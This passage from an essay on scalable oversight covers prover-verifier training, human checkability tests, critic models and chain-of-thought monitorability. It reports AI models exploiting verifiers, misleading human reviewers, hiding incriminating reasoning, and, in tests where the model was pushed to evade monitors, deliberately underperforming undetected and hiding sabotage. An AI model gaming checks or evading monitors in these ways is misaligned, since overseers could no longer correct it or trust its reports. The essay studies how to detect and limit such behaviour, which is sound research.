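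Some mathematicians admired the results. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal. Others couldn't follow the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware also mentions researchers who found nonsensical explanations in some of the papers.

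These complaints come from experts with no 45-second limit and concern the finished manuscripts, the texts people are supposed to check. But they are anecdotes about a few papers out of 722, and none of the reports compares those papers with human papers on equally difficult problems, which can also be very hard to read. The reports also don't describe how OpenAI trained the model, so they can't show whether training for a verifier's approval caused the poor writing. Information Age doesn't mention whether the paper described as fit for the bin had a Lean proof. If it did, mathematicians could accept the theorem and still learn almost nothing from the argument.

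## What does the gap mean for oversight?

When a verifier's scores rise during training, an overseer can conclude that the prover has become better at satisfying that verifier. The average score can look the same whether the prover is getting more problems right, writing more clearly or exploiting a weakness in the verifier. The overseer needs a sample of problems with known answers to learn whether more answers are correct, and a test with human checkers to learn whether people can check them.

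A more robust verifier supports a stronger conclusion, but only about the verifier. If a prover needs 8,000 training steps to find an exploit instead of 2,000, anyone attacking the verifier in the same way needs about four times as much training. Kirchner and colleagues interpret their results as a general increase in the compute an attacker would need, and say that the attacks they tried were far from complete. Neither the step count nor the score shows whether people can spot the wrong answers that the verifier still accepts.

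Kirchner and colleagues nevertheless consider training against small verifiers a promising method of scalable oversight, which means supervising models whose work people can't easily judge unaided. They base this on the results with human evaluators from checkability training, and they don't make the same claim for iterative Goodharting.

### Training target, filter or reading aid

How much the gap matters depends on how the developer uses the verifier. Training a model on the verifier's score changes what the model writes, so a verifier error rate measured before training can become badly out of date. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. About 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. If training teaches the model to write wrong answers that pass 60% of the time, that share rises to about 6.6%, even though the verifier and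 the model's overall error rate haven't changed.

A verifier used as a filter only discards finished answers that score badly. This can reduce the number of mistakes people accept, even if the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. In the earlier example of 100 wrong answers, the verifier caught 70 and people caught 60. Without the filter, people accept 40 wrong answers. With it, they see only 30, and they accept 20 of those if they and the verifier mostly miss the same mistakes, 12 if their misses are unrelated, and 5 if they mostly miss different ones. In the first case, people catch only a third of the mistakes they see, but they accept half as many as they would without the filter.

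Those figures hold only if people check just as carefully when they know a filter has already run. They also don't count the right answers that the filter throws away. A developer who generates thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score is optimising quite hard, so that answer may well exploit the verifier.

A developer who trains a model against a verifier and then filters its answers with the same verifier will get little from the filter, because the model has already learned to pass it. A separate verifier is a better filter, though it may still make many of the same mistakes.

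A verifier can also help a human reviewer, who sees its score or written criticisms before deciding. However, the reviewer can easily copy the score. A reviewer who always follows a verifier that is 90% accurate will also be 90% accurate, but will catch nothing that the verifier missed, so the developer would be paying for a human check that adds no protection.

### How many wrong answers get through?

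An overseer usually cares about the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong, f the false positive rate, and a the share of right answers that people accept. The wrong share of accepted answers is

ef / (ef + (1 − e)a).

Wen and colleagues found that reviewers' false positive rate on programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the model was trained on a reward that imitated human judgement. The table shows what those rates would mean for 10,000 programs if 10% were wrong and reviewers accepted 90% of the right ones. The 10% and 90% are assumptions, not results from the study.

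| Out of 10,000 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Wrong but accepted | 296 | 479 |
| Share of all programs accepted | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 3.5% | 5.6% |

Human approval rises by almost two percentage points, which would look like progress to a developer who tracked only approval, but people also accept 62% more wrong programs. Wen and colleagues warn about this kind of illusory improvement. They add that developers can't count on noticing it by checking a few examples, because the same answers can mislead them too.

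Better models could offset the effect. With these false positive rates, the share of all programs that are wrong would have to fall from 10% to about 6.4% to bring the share of accepted programs that are wrong back to 3.5%. The problem is larger on harder work. If 40% of all programs are wrong, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 18% to 26%.

The calculation uses rates from programs that both the starting and the trained model got wrong, and these programs were probably harder than average. People may also be less vigilant when only one program in ten is wrong, which could raise the false positive rates both before and after training.

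### A human test for each training round

A developer could look for this problem by running a human test at the end of every round. The test should use a version of the model that the developer might release. It should also include the same set of answers from the starting model every time, as a reference.

Reviewers would see equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. Most of the wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, since these are the ones people will meet in use. The developer should also plant some errors and reuse the same ones every round. If reviewers suddenly miss more of the planted errors, the likely cause is a change in the reviewers or the conditions, because the errors are the same. The developer should report the results for planted errors separately, as they may be easier to catch than natural ones.

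Each round needs fresh reviewers, so that nobody has practised on earlier rounds or remembers the reference answers. The reviewers should see the new model's answers, the reference answers and the planted errors in random order, without knowing which is which. Everyone gets the same time and tools, matched to the conditions in which people will check the model's work. The developer compares the new model with the reference within the same group of reviewers, so a weak group in one round won't look like a decline in checkability.

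The main result would be the false positive rate for each model's own mistakes, and the developer should report the false negative rate beside it. The false positive rate on wrong answers that the verifier scored highly would also be useful, because a filter would pass those mistakes on to people.

Before the round begins, the developer should write down how many judgements to collect and which result will stop training. It's safer to continue only if the data rule out a rise in false positives of more than, say, five percentage points. Stopping only after a statistically significant rise would give the developer an incentive to run a small study, which would rarely detect one. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of 400 wrong reference answers and 33% of 400 wrong answers from the new model. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise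 of 9.4, so training stops because a rise of more than five points hasn't been ruled out.

If the developer could decide afterwards how many more judgements to collect, they could keep collecting them until the interval happened to look acceptable. If they used the verdicts as a training reward, the model could learn to mislead the reviewers. The test would then lose its value as an independent check.

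### Would this cost too much?

Human studies are slower and more expensive than running a verifier, a good reason not to use people for every training step. Testing with people at the end of each round needs far fewer judgements. At 45 seconds each, the 15,983 judgements in the main study by Kirchner and colleagues took at most 200 hours. Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of human study.

Under the five-point rule, with false positive rates near 30%, a developer would need about 650 wrong answers from each model, even if the two measured rates were equal. Adding the same number of right answers brings the total to 2,600 independent judgements, not counting any planted errors. These would take 32.5 hours at 45 seconds each, or 433 hours at ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues paid at most $9 for a verdict on a program, so at their rates the reviewers' pay would be no more than $23,400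 per round.

A company training a frontier model can afford that, though many academic groups probably can't. Testing on research mathematics would cost much more, because a single check can take an expert days. A developer could then test fewer rounds or accept a less precise result, but should report which changes in checkability the test was too small to detect.

Reviewers can work in parallel, so 433 hours of judging need not delay training by weeks. Fifty people could finish in a little over one working day. Recruiting and screening them would take longer, but the developer can do that while the model is still training.

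### What if people can't check the work at all?

Measuring human accuracy would still be useful if future models produced work that no person can judge, because the test can show when this happens. If reviewers accept 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the answers they accept are wrong as often as the ones they reject. An overseer who knew that would stop treating human approval as evidence.

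The objection is also too sweeping, because checking a result can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take several minutes by hand, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. Kirchner and colleagues say the central hypothesis behind many oversight methods is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a program with good tests or a theorem with a formal proof, but much less so for advice whose consequences will take twenty years to appear.

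The test also requires known correct answers, which may not be available for the work that people find hardest. A developer can use problems whose answers are known but hidden from the reviewers, or give non-specialists questions that specialists have already settled. These tests measure how people cope with a gap in ability, but applying the results to a model more capable than every specialist requires extrapolation.

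The same difficulty arises in training. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where trusted answers are too hard or expensive to obtain. They suggest, but didn't test, that training on varied problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them. They also mention using convincingness as a signal when no answers are available, but that would make the method more like iterative Goodharting, which hasn't been shown to benefit humans.

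Some correct judgements are hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain in writing. A written solution won't make such a judgement checkable, however the model was trained.

### Do critiques and decomposition help people?

A developer can give the reader more help instead of changing the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The study is unusually relevant here because the critiques helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead, as well as with natural flaws. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on helping human evaluators doesn't include such errors.

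In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critic models to review code written by ChatGPT. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on natural errors people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

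A critic that helps reviewers catch errors can still do more harm than good if it raises too many false alarms. For example, reviewers working without a critic might check 1,000 programs, 100 of them wrong, and accept 48% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. If a critic lowered those rates to 30% and 80%, they would accept 18 fewer wrong programs but reject 90 more right ones. That is a good trade if a bug could crash an aircraft, but probably not for a hobby website.

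The preference for model critiques is also a form of approval. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the critics could in principle learn to write persuasive but false criticisms. The study's bug counts are stronger evidence than the preference, because counting the real bugs people find guards against this better than asking which critique they like.

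Another approach splits a solution into pieces. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong, Ke et al., 2024), a model divided flawed programs into simpler parts, each with its own subtask. The researchers chose among possible divisions using data on how easily people had repaired earlier programs. In 177 hours of human study, non-experts given these divisions solved 33.3% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast, and matched unaided experts.

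Success in that study meant repairing the program, a demanding standard that people can't meet by agreeing with whatever they read. But the study doesn't show how often people would accept a wrong program if nobody had told them it might need repair. Lim and colleagues showed that splitting a solution into parts doesn't always make its errors easier to find.

The kind of help matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking factual claims with an AI assistant. The assistant improved accuracy overall, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. People's trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits with the advantage of debate over a single adviser.

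These studies suggest that critiques and evidence are more promising than a bare score. But each study tested one assistant at one stage of its development. A developer who retrains the assistant along with the prover would need to repeat the human test, because an assistant that was reliable on the prover's earlier mistakes may miss its new ones.

### Should graders see the model's reasoning?

A reasoning model writes a trace before its answer, so a developer has to decide whether a verifier should score the trace too. Rewarding readable reasoning might make the trace more useful to overseers, but it might also teach the model to write whatever reasoning graders approve of.

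OpenAI has a policy against directly grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving, so the overseer would see better-looking traces but know less about the model. Kirchner and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2024 as a reason for their two-model proposal.

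The policy has proved hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

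Anthropic appears to have a similar aim, since it describes its exposure of reasoning to the reward function as accidental. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that about 8% of reasoning traces had reached the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and there had been an earlier, smaller exposure in Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the earlier error.

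OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The monitor is often another model, and a reasoning trace can reveal an intention to cheat without helping anyone check a proof, so monitorability and human checkability need separate tests. An overseer may still want both. OpenAI also found a tradeoff similar to the legibility tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

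That study found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability by much. But on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

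OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its alignment tests suggested Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues studied how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better base models and some architectural changes improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers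 call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Researchers at some laboratories had anticipated the problem. In July 2025, around forty of them, including people from OpenAI and Google, published a position paper that described monitoring a model's reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Results from a human test in each round would fit well in that documentation.

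There may be a safer way to train the reasoning itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or correctness labels. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had taught the model to evade a monitor.

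This reward doesn't depend on a monitor's approval, so it avoids one obvious incentive to deceive. But reasoning can predict the model's answer very well even when that answer is wrong. For example, the flawed working for the age of Shawna's father predicts perfectly that the model will answer 75, but a reader would still have to spot the error.
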